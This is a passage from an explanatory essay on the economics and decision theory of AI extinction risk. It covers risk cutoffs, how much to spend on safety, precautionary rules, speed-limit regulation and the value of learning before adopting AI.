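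Growiec and Prettner reply that AI might make other causes of extinction either more or less likely, and that the risk from those causes is tiny compared with the risk from AI. This does not answer Jones's point about medicine, because cancer, heart disease and other ordinary causes of death kill about 1 per cent of the population in his model every year. Reducing those deaths is a large benefit even if the chance of extinction from causes other than AI is negligible.

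In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk only if AI does not lengthen lives. When he lowered the discount rate, apart from mortality, from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent a year, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. (The rate can be negative because the model subtracts the birth rate from it.) As the total discount rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff, because the planner would be risking an endless future in which people would have become rich anyway.

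When AI also halved mortality, the same change raised the cutoff from 30 to 91 per cent. With births unchanged, lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future gives enormous weight to the extra people. Jones argued that population growth was not essential to a high cutoff, and gave an example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population once, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50 per cent risk. That is still very high, but the endless growth accounts for the difference between 50 and 91 per cent.

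These results show a gap in the case for a ceiling, because a ceiling on each person's utility does not limit total welfare if the number of people or the length of their lives is unlimited. The best-known consequence, which Houlden mentions, is that a planner who maximizes expected total welfare would accept a coin toss between extinction and slightly more than doubling the value of the world, and would accept it again every time it was offered, almost certainly leaving nobody alive.

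### How much to spend on safety

The cutoffs assume that nobody can make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, dropped this assumption and asked how much people should spend to reduce the risk if AI is on its way. He started from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, largely by limiting their own activities to avoid it. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones did not claim that the response to Covid was the right size. Using an early mortality estimate of 0.44 per cent, he had previously calculated with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow that people should have been willing to give up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

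In the main version of the AI model, there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of a decade. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones assumed that people care only about themselves, value their remaining lives at 180 years of consumption, and have a γ of 2. He found that they should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

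| Change to the main version | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

The right amount to spend on safety can also be zero. In the main version, by Jones's approximation, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of survival. It would buy less than one dollar's worth if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or if spending were only a fifth as effective.

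Nobody has good evidence on safety productivity, or how much a given effort lowers the risk. Jones therefore ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk of between 0 and 2 per cent and a removable share of that risk ranging from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. When he raised the maximum risk to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent, and spending nothing was best in only 13 per cent of runs.

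In each run, people choose a budget knowing exactly how large the risk is and how well spending works. A real government has to set one budget without knowing either, so these averages are not quite a recommendation. The simulations still show that a substantial budget is right under many different assumptions, and that the main reason to spend nothing would be that safety work has little effect.

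Lashkari, who discussed the paper at a conference, questioned the comparison with Covid. The pandemic was killing identifiable people and the cost of avoiding it was clear, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less obvious what spending on it would achieve. He suggested climate change as another comparison. The United States spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on it. He also listed biases that could distort the surveys of AI researchers, such as the tendency to overstate small probabilities.

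His most important point is that Jones treats spending on safety as separate from the decision to develop AI, although most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how companies develop it. By Lashkari's figures, American investment in AI was about 1 per cent of GDP, so a safety budget of 15.8 per cent of GDP would be about sixteen times that investment. A government would consider slowing the industry down long before spending that much, but Jones's model does not include that option.

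Jones thought the companies were unlikely to spend enough without intervention, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. He raised the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Who gets the gains?

A planner who adds up everyone's gains may favour AI even if most people would rather block it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models how this could happen. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write all of the paper except a preface and an appendix. In the model, ordinary households can buy shares in public AI companies but not in private or future ones, so they cannot fully insure themselves against an AI boom that makes other people rich and takes away their own income.

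In the paper's example, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that AI suddenly raises total consumption by half. The household starts with 70 per cent of all consumption. If AI makes this jump, the household has a 70 per cent chance of ending up with everything. Otherwise its share halves, and it consumes a quarter less than before even though the economy is richer. Blocking AI would reduce its consumption by 1 per cent for ever. With γ = 10, the household blocks AI, although AI always makes the economy as a whole richer. If it could buy shares in all the AI companies, it would let AI go ahead.

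Chen warns in the preface that the general result behind this example is wrong as the AI agents wrote it, and holds only if the model leaves out extinction. The agents used the standard utility formula without Jones's added constant, so life always has a negative utility. They then gave extinction a utility of zero, which made it the best possible outcome. The example still works without extinction, but only at a very high γ. At γ = 2, and even at γ = 8, the same household would let AI go ahead.

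Growiec and Prettner worry that the people who decide for everyone whether to accept the risk, probably a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, may be unusually willing to take risks or feel that competition leaves them no choice. The planner in these models has the preferences of a typical person, so a risk far above the planner's cutoff may still look acceptable to the people in charge.

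Government transfers could reduce the household's reason to block AI. Chen's paper gives a case in which AI makes the economy ten times as large but cuts the household's share by 95 per cent, so its consumption halves. If the government taxed the AI owners at 30 per cent and wasted more than a quarter of the money, the household would still have three and a half times its original consumption. But the household has to decide whether to block AI before any of this happens, so it would need to trust the government to collect the tax from people who had just become extremely rich.

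## What should be chosen when both stopping and continuing could end in disaster?

In Jones's second model, people who forgo AI are safe from extinction and slowly get richer. In reality, they would still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has thought of yet. AI might help prevent some of these, or it might make them worse. If AI would prevent an extinction that nothing else could, stopping its development would also end in disaster.

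Under precautionary principles, people should guard against serious harm even when nobody has proved that it will happen. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that such a principle forbids every course of action, including inaction, because each could do serious harm. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) likewise compares regulation to a new technology, with its own benefits and risks.

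Unlimited stakes make the problem worse, because expected utility cannot rank two infinite expected losses, even when one disaster is a thousand times more likely. If AI could also bring an infinite gain, as in Jones's model when γ is 1 or less, the expected utility of continuing is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

De Blanc (2018), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a related result about an agent that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program could express. More complicated hypotheses get lower probabilities, but these stay above a bound that a computer could calculate, while the largest payoffs grow faster than anything a computer could calculate. So if utility is unbounded, infinitely many hypotheses each add or subtract at least one unit of expected utility, and the sum never settles on a value. This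 happens for every untried option, so the agent cannot compare them by expected utility. The problem disappears if utility has both a floor and a ceiling.

### Several catastrophes at once

Even when all the losses are finite, people cannot judge catastrophes one at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed this with a simple example in *Averting Catastrophes*. Two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless people prevent them. Preventing either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, now and in the future. In this example, γ is 2 and people do not discount the future.

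If there were only one catastrophe, people would give up at most 33 per cent of their consumption to prevent it. If the other were also coming, they would give up as much as 40 per cent, because they would expect to be poorer and a further loss would hurt more. Each project costs 35 per cent, so each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But total welfare is −5 if they prevent neither catastrophe, −4.62 if they prevent one and −4.73 if they prevent both. They should therefore prevent only one, because paying for the first project makes them poorer and the second sacrifice would hurt more than the first.

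Martin and Pindyck summarize the general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply", with both measured in utility. Even starting with the best project and working down the list can lead to the wrong choice. In another of their examples, which has three catastrophes, the first is the best one to prevent if people can prevent only one, but the best choice overall is to prevent only the other two.

They also applied the rule to rough estimates for seven dangers: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing each one was worth more than it cost, but at γ = 2 people should prevent only five, leaving out climate change and earthquakes. At γ = 4, people should prevent the climate catastrophe, which is unlikely but severe, and leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

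AI was not on the list, and the formula cannot handle extinction, because it sets no lower limit on utility and would make the loss infinite. Martin and Pindyck also had to assume that the tails of their catastrophes were thin enough to keep expected utility finite, the condition Nordhaus derived in his critique of Weitzman. But their result still affects the case for stopping AI, because a society might be willing to pay 83 per cent of its consumption to remove the risk from AI, and a large share to remove the risk of nuclear war, but be unable to pay both.

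Martin and Pindyck's rule covers "bonanzas", projects that make something good more likely, as well as catastrophes. Stopping AI would be an unusual project because it would remove one possible catastrophe, give up a possible bonanza, and perhaps leave in place other catastrophes that AI would have prevented. Anyone assessing a stop has to count all these effects together.

### One payoff table and three rules

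We can compare the options on the utility scale that follows from Jones's estimates at γ = 2. Extinction is worth 0, today's life is worth 6, and success with AI is worth 7, the most that any amount of consumption can provide. Regret is the difference between what people get and the best they could have got in the same situation.

| | AI would succeed | AI would kill everyone | Only AI could prevent another extinction |
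|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of stopping | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Utility of continuing | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Regret after stopping | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Regret after continuing | 0 | 6 | 0 |

If we leave out the last column for now, the expected utility of continuing is 7(1 − q), where q is the probability that AI would kill everyone. Stopping has a certain utility of 6, so continuing is better if q is less than 1/7, or about 14 per cent. Jones's cutoff for infinite consumption was only 7.1 per cent, because in his model people also get richer without AI.

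People who do not know the probabilities can use maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst result of stopping is 6 and the worst result of continuing is 0, so maximin favours stopping. They can also use minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest possible regret is 1 for stopping and 6 for continuing, so this rule also favours stopping.

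The last column adds a case in which an engineered pandemic would kill everyone and only advanced AI could design a defence in time. Both options now have a worst case of 0, so maximin gives a tie. The largest possible regret is 7 for stopping and 6 for continuing, so minimax regret now favours continuing. This holds for any values on this scale, as long as success with AI is better than life today.

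Both rules change their verdict however unlikely the pandemic is. Expected utility changes gradually. If r is the probability that only AI could prevent another extinction, a stop is worth 6(1 − r), and continuing is better when

q < (1 + 6r)/7.

A 1 per cent chance of a disaster that only AI could prevent raises the acceptable risk of AI catastrophe from 14.3 to 15.1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance raises it to 22.9 per cent.

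One common way to break a tie under maximin is to compare the second-worst outcomes. In the table these are 6 for stopping and 7 for continuing, so continuing wins. But suppose someone divides the middle column in two, according to whether AI kills everyone on purpose or by accident. The danger is the same, but continuing now has two outcomes of 0 and stopping has only one, so the tie-break favours stopping.

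Philosophers also disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret is the cautious rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake or make no difference, but it would harm animals that drink the water. The loss of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if people add the chemical and the lake dies anyway. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because the largest regret is then 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing when the chemical would have worked. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo.

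People know something about the probabilities for AI, but they aren't sure of them. Among the conservative rules, Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, lists a softer form of maximin that takes a range of probabilities and chooses the option with the highest expected utility under the worst probabilities in that range. Suppose we use only the first two columns. If the highest credible q is 10 per cent, the median answer from Kauk's AI models, continuing is worth 6.3 and is better than stopping. If it is 16.2 per cent, the mean answer of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, continuing is worth 5.9 and stopping is better. To use this rule, people have to agree on which estimates are credible.

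### The case for precaution

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is often a bad rule. It ranks an option that yields 7 or 6 above one that yields 15 or 5, even if the 15 is almost certain. In 2006 he defended it only for cases that meet four conditions based on John Rawls's work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them roughly as follows.

1. People cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
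2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

AI seems to meet most of these conditions. Estimates of extinction risk are very unreliable, extinction is unacceptable, and many AI researchers consider it a credible threat. If utility has a ceiling, people also have little to gain, because life today already provides 6 of the 7 possible units of utility. Someone who accepts this can support a stop without knowing whether the risk is 1 or 10 per cent.

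The second condition is harder to meet if AI would also cure diseases. Jones's planner at γ = 2 would accept a 26 per cent risk of extinction to halve mortality, so the planner cares a great deal about that gain. Gardiner's argument also works only if stopping is safe, because the option maximin selects must guarantee an acceptable minimum. Stopping isn't safe if the last column of the table describes a realistic possibility.

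Although Sunstein criticized the general precautionary principle, he proposed a narrower anti-catastrophe principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under this principle, a government may reasonably concentrate on avoiding the worst outcome when that outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to it. But he thought the government should still consider what the precautions would cost and what new dangers they would create.

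Nassim Taleb and colleagues make a different argument, based on ruin. A casino can average its wins and losses over many bets, but a gambler who loses everything cannot keep betting. Humanity would be in the gambler's position if it kept accepting risks of extinction, as in Häggström's example of repeated product launches. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, an article on the website of Taleb's co-author Rupert Read, treats ruin separately because a ruined system cannot recover. Taleb and colleagues would apply their principle only to dangers that could spread through and destroy a whole system, so it does not forbid every risky activity.

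This is a strong reason not to treat each new AI model as a separate small gamble. But it does not show that stopping is safest, because other causes of ruin would remain. Suppose those causes carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, as the Stern Review assumed. After 51 years the total risk is about 5 per cent, the same as from a single 5 per cent gamble on an AI that would then remove every other danger. At 0.01 per cent a year, reaching that total takes 513 years. Few people expect AI to remove every other danger, so the two risks would take longer to become equal. Even so, someone who wants only to minimize the chance of ruin has to compare them.

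### Rival catastrophes

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that the strongest precautionary principles defeat themselves. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain his argument in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. Every precautionary principle specifies a kind of damage, how much people must know about it, and a remedy. In what Manson calls the catastrophe principle, the damage is catastrophic, and the mere possibility that an activity will cause it is enough to require the remedy.

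Manson compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. A standard objection is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Since both gods are possible, the wager gives no reason to believe. Similarly, a precaution could always lead to catastrophe itself. An argument that requires stopping AI merely because it might cause a catastrophe would also forbid stopping, because AI might save humanity.

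One reply is to take precautions only against imagined disasters that reach some minimum level of plausibility, as the philosopher Jeroen Hopster proposes. Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence people require, the less the precautionary principle applies to the poorly understood dangers it was meant for. A standard loose enough to include superintelligence, which nobody has observed, may also include many rival threats.

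The two possibilities need not be equally plausible, though. AI would be the only rescue only if another danger threatened everyone, every other defence failed, and AI arrived in time and worked. Each of these is uncertain. Growiec and Prettner also consider the extinction risk from other causes tiny compared with the risk from AI. If they are right, the possibility that stopping ends in disaster does not cancel the argument for stopping. But anyone who argues this way is comparing probabilities, and no longer relying on the mere possibility of disaster.

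People can be more cautious than expected utility allows and still take probabilities into account. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for pessimism. One is ambiguity aversion, where people who don't know the probabilities act as if those probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, where people give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities.

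The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a formal theory of risk avoidance. In one simple version, people start from the value of the worst outcome and add the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. Suppose extinction is worth 0, stopping AI is worth 6, and surviving with AI is worth 7. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, continuing is worth 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, under ordinary expected utility, which is better than stopping. Under risk avoidance, continuing is worth 0.81 × 7, or 5.7, which is worse than stopping. The highest acceptable risk from AI falls from 14.3 to 7.4 per cent. It rises only slightly, to 8.3 per cent, if there is also a 1 per cent chance of another extinction that only AI could prevent.

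Even a sound precautionary principle might not require a stop. Many statements of the principle call only for "precautionary measures" without specifying which kind. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between giving up an activity, making harm less likely, reducing the harm it does, and preparing to repair the damage afterwards. A stop gives up the activity, while pacing it and using the time gained for more safety research is meant to make harm less likely. Stronger defences against engineered pandemics would reduce the harm.

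### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Expected utility has its own problem with extreme stakes, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if utility has no upper limit, the stranger can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* how hard this is to avoid. Imagine someone who is sure to live for one more year. They can exchange this for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, and then keep making similar exchanges. Each one multiplies the possible years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by only a thousandth of its current value. After 50,000 exchanges, the chance of living at all is less than one in 10^21.

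Someone who refuses to end up there must either turn down one of the exchanges, giving up an enormous gain to avoid a minute increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. A ceiling on utility leads to turning down an exchange, because at some point multiplying the reward by ten adds almost no utility.

Hayden Wilkinson defends accepting such long odds in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He argues that the alternatives are worse, partly because people who reject long odds may have to base a choice on events in distant places or times that the choice cannot affect.

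If the risk is several per cent, people can decide about AI without settling this debate. A 5 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people means an expected loss of 400 million lives, not counting future generations. Refusing to gamble on tiny probabilities does not justify ignoring a 5 per cent risk, which is higher than the chance of rolling a double six with two dice (about 2.8 per cent).

The same problem arises at much lower probabilities. One person might put the risk from AI at one in a billion, but still want to stop because trillions of future lives are at stake. Another might want to continue despite a 10 per cent risk, because there is a one-in-a-billion chance that AI will save those same lives from something else. Both are relying on a very small probability.

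### A speed limit with a worst-case guarantee

The payoff table offers only two options, but a government could also let AI advance step by step. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask which rule a regulator should set for a firm that may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others.

In the model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. A firm can scale it up but not back down. Scaling up increases the benefit to society if the technology is good and the harm if it is bad. People learn about the technology as it is scaled up and as time passes. A regulator can tax the firm, cap the technology or do both, and can change the terms as it learns more.

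The regulator wants the rule with the best worst case across everything the firm might know or want. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit is such a rule. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would take the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It forbids the firm to go further and does not tax development below that limit. The limit changes as new information arrives.

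An invented example shows why this works. Suppose a good technology brings society a gain of 1 and a bad one a loss of 4, while the firm would gain 1 or lose 1. Society should go ahead only if the chance that the technology is bad is below 20 per cent, but the firm would go ahead at anything below 50 per cent. If the regulator puts the chance at 30 per cent, it sets the limit at zero and the firm has to wait. If the regulator puts it at 10 per cent, it allows the technology. If the firm then privately learns that the chance is 60 per cent, it will hold back, which is also best for society.

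A firm that is less cautious than society will therefore go slower than the limit only when this is also good for society. The regulator does at least as well as it would by running the technology itself. It cannot guarantee a better result, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The proof also covers firms that hold back to wait for new information.

Of the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. That matters because governments find it hard to bind their successors. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025), reached a similar result for a limit that changes with new information. It also found that without such robust rules, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

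The guarantee assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's level and enforce the limit, that there is one firm and no foreign rival, and that the firm is never more cautious than society. The model also sets the value of having none of the technology at zero, whether the technology is good or bad, so a disaster that AI would have prevented can be included only as a larger gain from developing AI.

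Most importantly for the argument about fat tails, the worst case covers what the firm knows and wants, but not how dangerous the technology is. The regulator starts with a definite probability that the technology is bad. If that probability is high enough, the best cap may be zero permanently, which amounts to a stop. A cap that stays at zero until reassuring news arrives works as a pause, and one that rises gradually is pacing. Koh and Sanguanmoo give a strong reason to use a cap instead of a tax, but where to set it still depends on the probability of catastrophe and on what people would lose by waiting.

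A regulator may also want to limit delay, for instance because it fears that a rival will overtake the leading lab. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) shows that a regulator cannot guarantee both a tight cap on the monthly hazard and a deadline for development unless it knows that safety research is productive enough. In Gan's scenario, which allows at most 12 months of delay, safety productivity has to be at least 57 per cent of the central estimate to meet both limits under any rule. If the regulator cannot rule out a lower figure, it has to decide in advance whether to give up the cap or the deadline.

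## Does the chance to learn favour waiting or going ahead?

In the payoff table, people had to choose immediately between stopping AI and continuing. They could instead wait until they have learned more about the danger. Waiting can be better than either choice if one of them is impossible to undo. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974, as did Claude Henry independently. Arrow and Fisher had in mind wild land, which people can build on at any time but cannot easily restore.

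Suppose a dam in a wild valley has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 more than the valley, and a 40 per cent chance of being worth 12 less. Building it now is worth 1.2 on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if people will soon know which case they are in, they can wait, build the dam only in the good case, and expect a gain of 6. The difference of 4.8 is the option value, the gain from keeping the choice open until they know more.

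This gain arises even without risk aversion, since the example only averages the payoffs. But it depends on the dam being permanent. If people could remove it for free and get the valley back, they could build now and correct any mistake later. The gain also depends on people learning something that could change their minds.

### Permanent losses on both sides

Weitzman admitted that his two-period model left out the option value of waiting, but he saw two dilemmas in applying the idea to the climate. The first is that both choices are hard to undo. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which favours cutting emissions early. But people can't recover the money they spend on clean energy if the danger turns out to be small, which favours waiting.

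His second dilemma concerns time. Climate change is slow, so people have more chance to learn and change course than they would in a biotechnology disaster. But the climate takes centuries to respond fully to greenhouse gases. By the time people see how bad the warming is, they may already be committed to much more.

Extinction is the clearest example of an AI outcome that nobody can undo, but waiting also does permanent harm if people die of diseases that AI would have cured. Waiting is not entirely safe either, because, as Gan assumes, AI systems already in use can still cause a catastrophe while developers build nothing new. It is also unclear how much time people would have to react, since they might notice a harmful AI system within days, but it might do all its damage that quickly.

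### What a test is worth

We can add waiting to the payoff table, where Jones's estimates put extinction at 0, today's life at 6 and success with AI at 7. At a 10 per cent risk of extinction, going ahead is worth 6.3 and a permanent stop 6. Now suppose that people can wait for a perfect test of whether AI is safe. They will use AI in the 90 per cent of cases where it passes and do without it in the other 10 per cent, so waiting is worth

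0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.9,

less the cost of the delay. The last column of the table shows the most that the delay could cost before people would do better to choose at once.

| Chance that AI would kill everyone | Go ahead | Stop for good | Wait for a perfect test | Most the delay should cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.93 | 6 | 6.99 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 6 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 6 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
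| 50% | 3.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 6 | 6.1 | 0.1 |

The test is worth most, about 0.86, when the risk is one in seven, because going ahead and stopping are then equally good. It is worth less when the risk is 1 or 90 per cent, because people already have a fairly good idea of what to do. Going ahead and stopping permanently both give up the value of the test, since neither lets people act on the result. This is a reason to prefer a pause to a permanent stop.

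Real tests are imperfect. Suppose a test passes every safe system but catches only half of the dangerous ones. Waiting for it is worth 6.6 at a 10 per cent risk and 6.2 at a 20 per cent risk, before subtracting the losses from delay. If the test catches a third or fewer of the dangerous systems, it is worthless at a 20 per cent risk, because even a system that passed would be too dangerous to use.

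False alarms also make a test less useful. If the risk is 10 per cent, a test that catches half of dangerous systems but fails a third of safe ones is worthless. A system that failed it would have only a one-in-seven chance of being dangerous, so people would be no worse off using the system than stopping.

Without any test, waiting loses its advantage. If the risk is 10 per cent, people will face the same choice later and go ahead, having paid for the delay. If it is 20 per cent, they will keep refusing, and the pause will become a stop worth 6. (They might also use the time to make AI safer, but that depends on safety productivity and not on learning how dangerous AI is.)

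According to the second step of the fat-tail argument, nobody can learn the probability of catastrophe from experience. If so, people have little reason to pause in the hope of learning it. Someone who argues for a pause to allow time for learning has to believe that people understand the danger poorly now but can come to understand it.

### How fast can people learn about a fat tail?

Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, modelled how quickly such learning might happen for climate change. In their model, a planner decides each year how much the world should emit without knowing how strong the climate's feedbacks are, and this uncertainty gives climate sensitivity a fat tail. Each year the planner sees the new global temperature, which includes some random weather, and updates an estimate of climate sensitivity. The initial best estimate is 2.76°C, with a chance of about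 one in six that the true value is above 4.26°C.

Kelly and Tan defined the tail as everything more than 1.5°C above the planner's current best estimate. They simulated 50 possible true values of climate sensitivity, with 150 runs for each. On average, the planner needed 9 years to rule out the tail with 99 per cent confidence, and about 15 years for 99.9 per cent. Finding the true value to within 5 per cent took about 80 years.

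People can rule out the tail so quickly because ordinary temperatures are evidence against it. When the planet has already warmed by 0.8°C, the model predicts that next year will be about 0.1°C warmer if sensitivity is 4.26°C than if it is 2.76°C. Random weather typically moves the yearly temperature by about the same amount, so one year of data is weak evidence, but a decade is usually enough to tell the two sensitivities apart.

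The chance to learn also reduces how much people should do now. If the planner could never learn, the fat tail would justify emitting 38 per cent less today than if the climate sensitivity were known. With learning, it justifies emitting only 19 per cent less, and the extra carbon tax that the uncertainty justifies falls from about $23 to $9 a ton. In most cases the uncertainty hardly affects emissions after about 16 years.

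In this model, the chance to learn favours going ahead a little faster, even though greenhouse gases are hard to remove. The planner can make up for early mistakes, which explains the apparent conflict with the dam example. If climate sensitivity is really 5°C, the planner emits too much at first, gets within 1 per cent of the right level after 14 years, and stays slightly below the usual level for 53 years to compensate, which nobody could do after extinction.

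In *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, Hwang, Reynès and Tol (2017) also had a planner learn about climate sensitivity from yearly temperatures. They found that the more a fat tail strengthens the case for cutting emissions, the more the chance to learn weakens it again. In an earlier version, Hwang and colleagues found that learning left people who started with the wrong beliefs with less to regret.

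The dismal theorem implies that no finite amount of data can make the expected loss finite. But Kelly and Tan left out temperatures above about 27°C, and with that limit, learning can make a fat tail much less important, though the tail never becomes thin.

Climate scientists have learned more slowly than Kelly and Tan's planner. The planner starts in 2005 and, if climate sensitivity is close to the best estimate, typically rules out values above 4.26°C with 99.9 per cent confidence by 2015. In 2007, the UN climate panel gave a range of 2 to 4.5°C a probability of at least 66 per cent. In 2021, it gave a slightly wider range, 2 to 5°C, a probability of at least 90 per cent. That is real progress, but the panel was still less sure than the planner typically is by 2015.

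According to Conte and Kelly's *Understanding the Improbable* (2021), part of the difficulty is that some climate feedbacks take centuries, far longer than thermometer records cover, so scientists have to estimate the long-run response from a short-run one. These slow feedbacks are also the main reason the tail is fat. Conte and Kelly think studies of the temperature record have narrowed the uncertainty significantly, especially at the upper end, but they knew of no study that had tested whether the remaining tail is fat or thin.

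The planner in Kelly and Tan's model learns from warming. A year at 2°C above the pre-industrial temperature provides four times as much information as a year at 1°C, and a year without warming provides none. If people can learn about the dangers of AI only by using it, they will learn nothing by waiting. The two main economic models of learning about AI make opposite assumptions about whether people have to use it to learn about its dangers.

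### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn as time passes, even if they don't use AI. In their model, the economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or AI. AI may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster has the same probability of happening each year. It harms every sector that is using AI at the time, and some of those sectors cannot switch back to the old technology.

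Quiet years are therefore evidence of safety, as in the earlier example of an uncertain annual risk. In the main example, the chance of an eventual disaster starts at 20 per cent, and if there is one, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to 3 per cent.

A sector should start using AI when the extra output it gets this year is greater than the expected loss from being stuck with AI after a disaster. The expected loss is the future damage from being stuck, multiplied by three probabilities: that a disaster will ever happen, that it will happen this year if it ever does, and that the sector cannot switch back. In the example, these start at 20, 5 and 50 per cent, so each year of using AI initially carries a 0.5 per cent chance of getting stuck. The damage while stuck is one to five times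 the sector's output, depending on the sector.

The best policy is to adopt AI first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then slowly extend it to the others. Reaching every sector takes about 40 years if AI raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if AI raises it to 3.8 per cent.

People may have reason to adopt a technology more slowly even though it is better, because the damage grows with AI's abilities. Also, when growth is fast, more of the future's value lies far ahead, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. But by Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the first sectors would adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, while the most dangerous sectors would adopt it later.

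These waits are long partly because AI in the example is no better than the old technology at first, so people initially lose nothing by not using it. At the lower growth rate, it is still only about 6 per cent better after ten years. The model also works only if AI's growth rate is below the discount rate, which is 4 per cent in the example. It therefore cannot be applied to growth of 10 or 30 per cent a year unless the discount rate is much higher.

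The planner is cautious only because it can't switch back. Risk aversion plays no part, since the planner just adds up output and subtracts damage. If the possible damage is smaller than AI's output, the result reverses, and faster growth is a reason to adopt AI sooner. But Acemoglu and Lensman add that even a small chance of large damage would justify a longer wait.

If companies bore only part of the damage from AI, they would adopt it too quickly and might adopt it in the wrong sectors first. A social media company, for instance, might profit from disinformation that harms democracy. A separate tax on each sector could correct this, but governments might not know enough to set the rates. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule that keeps AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and lets the others use it.

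### Learning by using AI

Gans (2025, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*) argues that regulators may have to see AI in use to find out what harm it does. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not what happens to a school when every pupil has one. If people learn about harms from use, they may know no more after waiting than they did before.

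A two-period example shows how his model works. Using AI everywhere brings a gain of 1 in each period, but if AI is harmful, it also does damage of 4. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the harm, and if they use it everywhere, they are certain to discover it.

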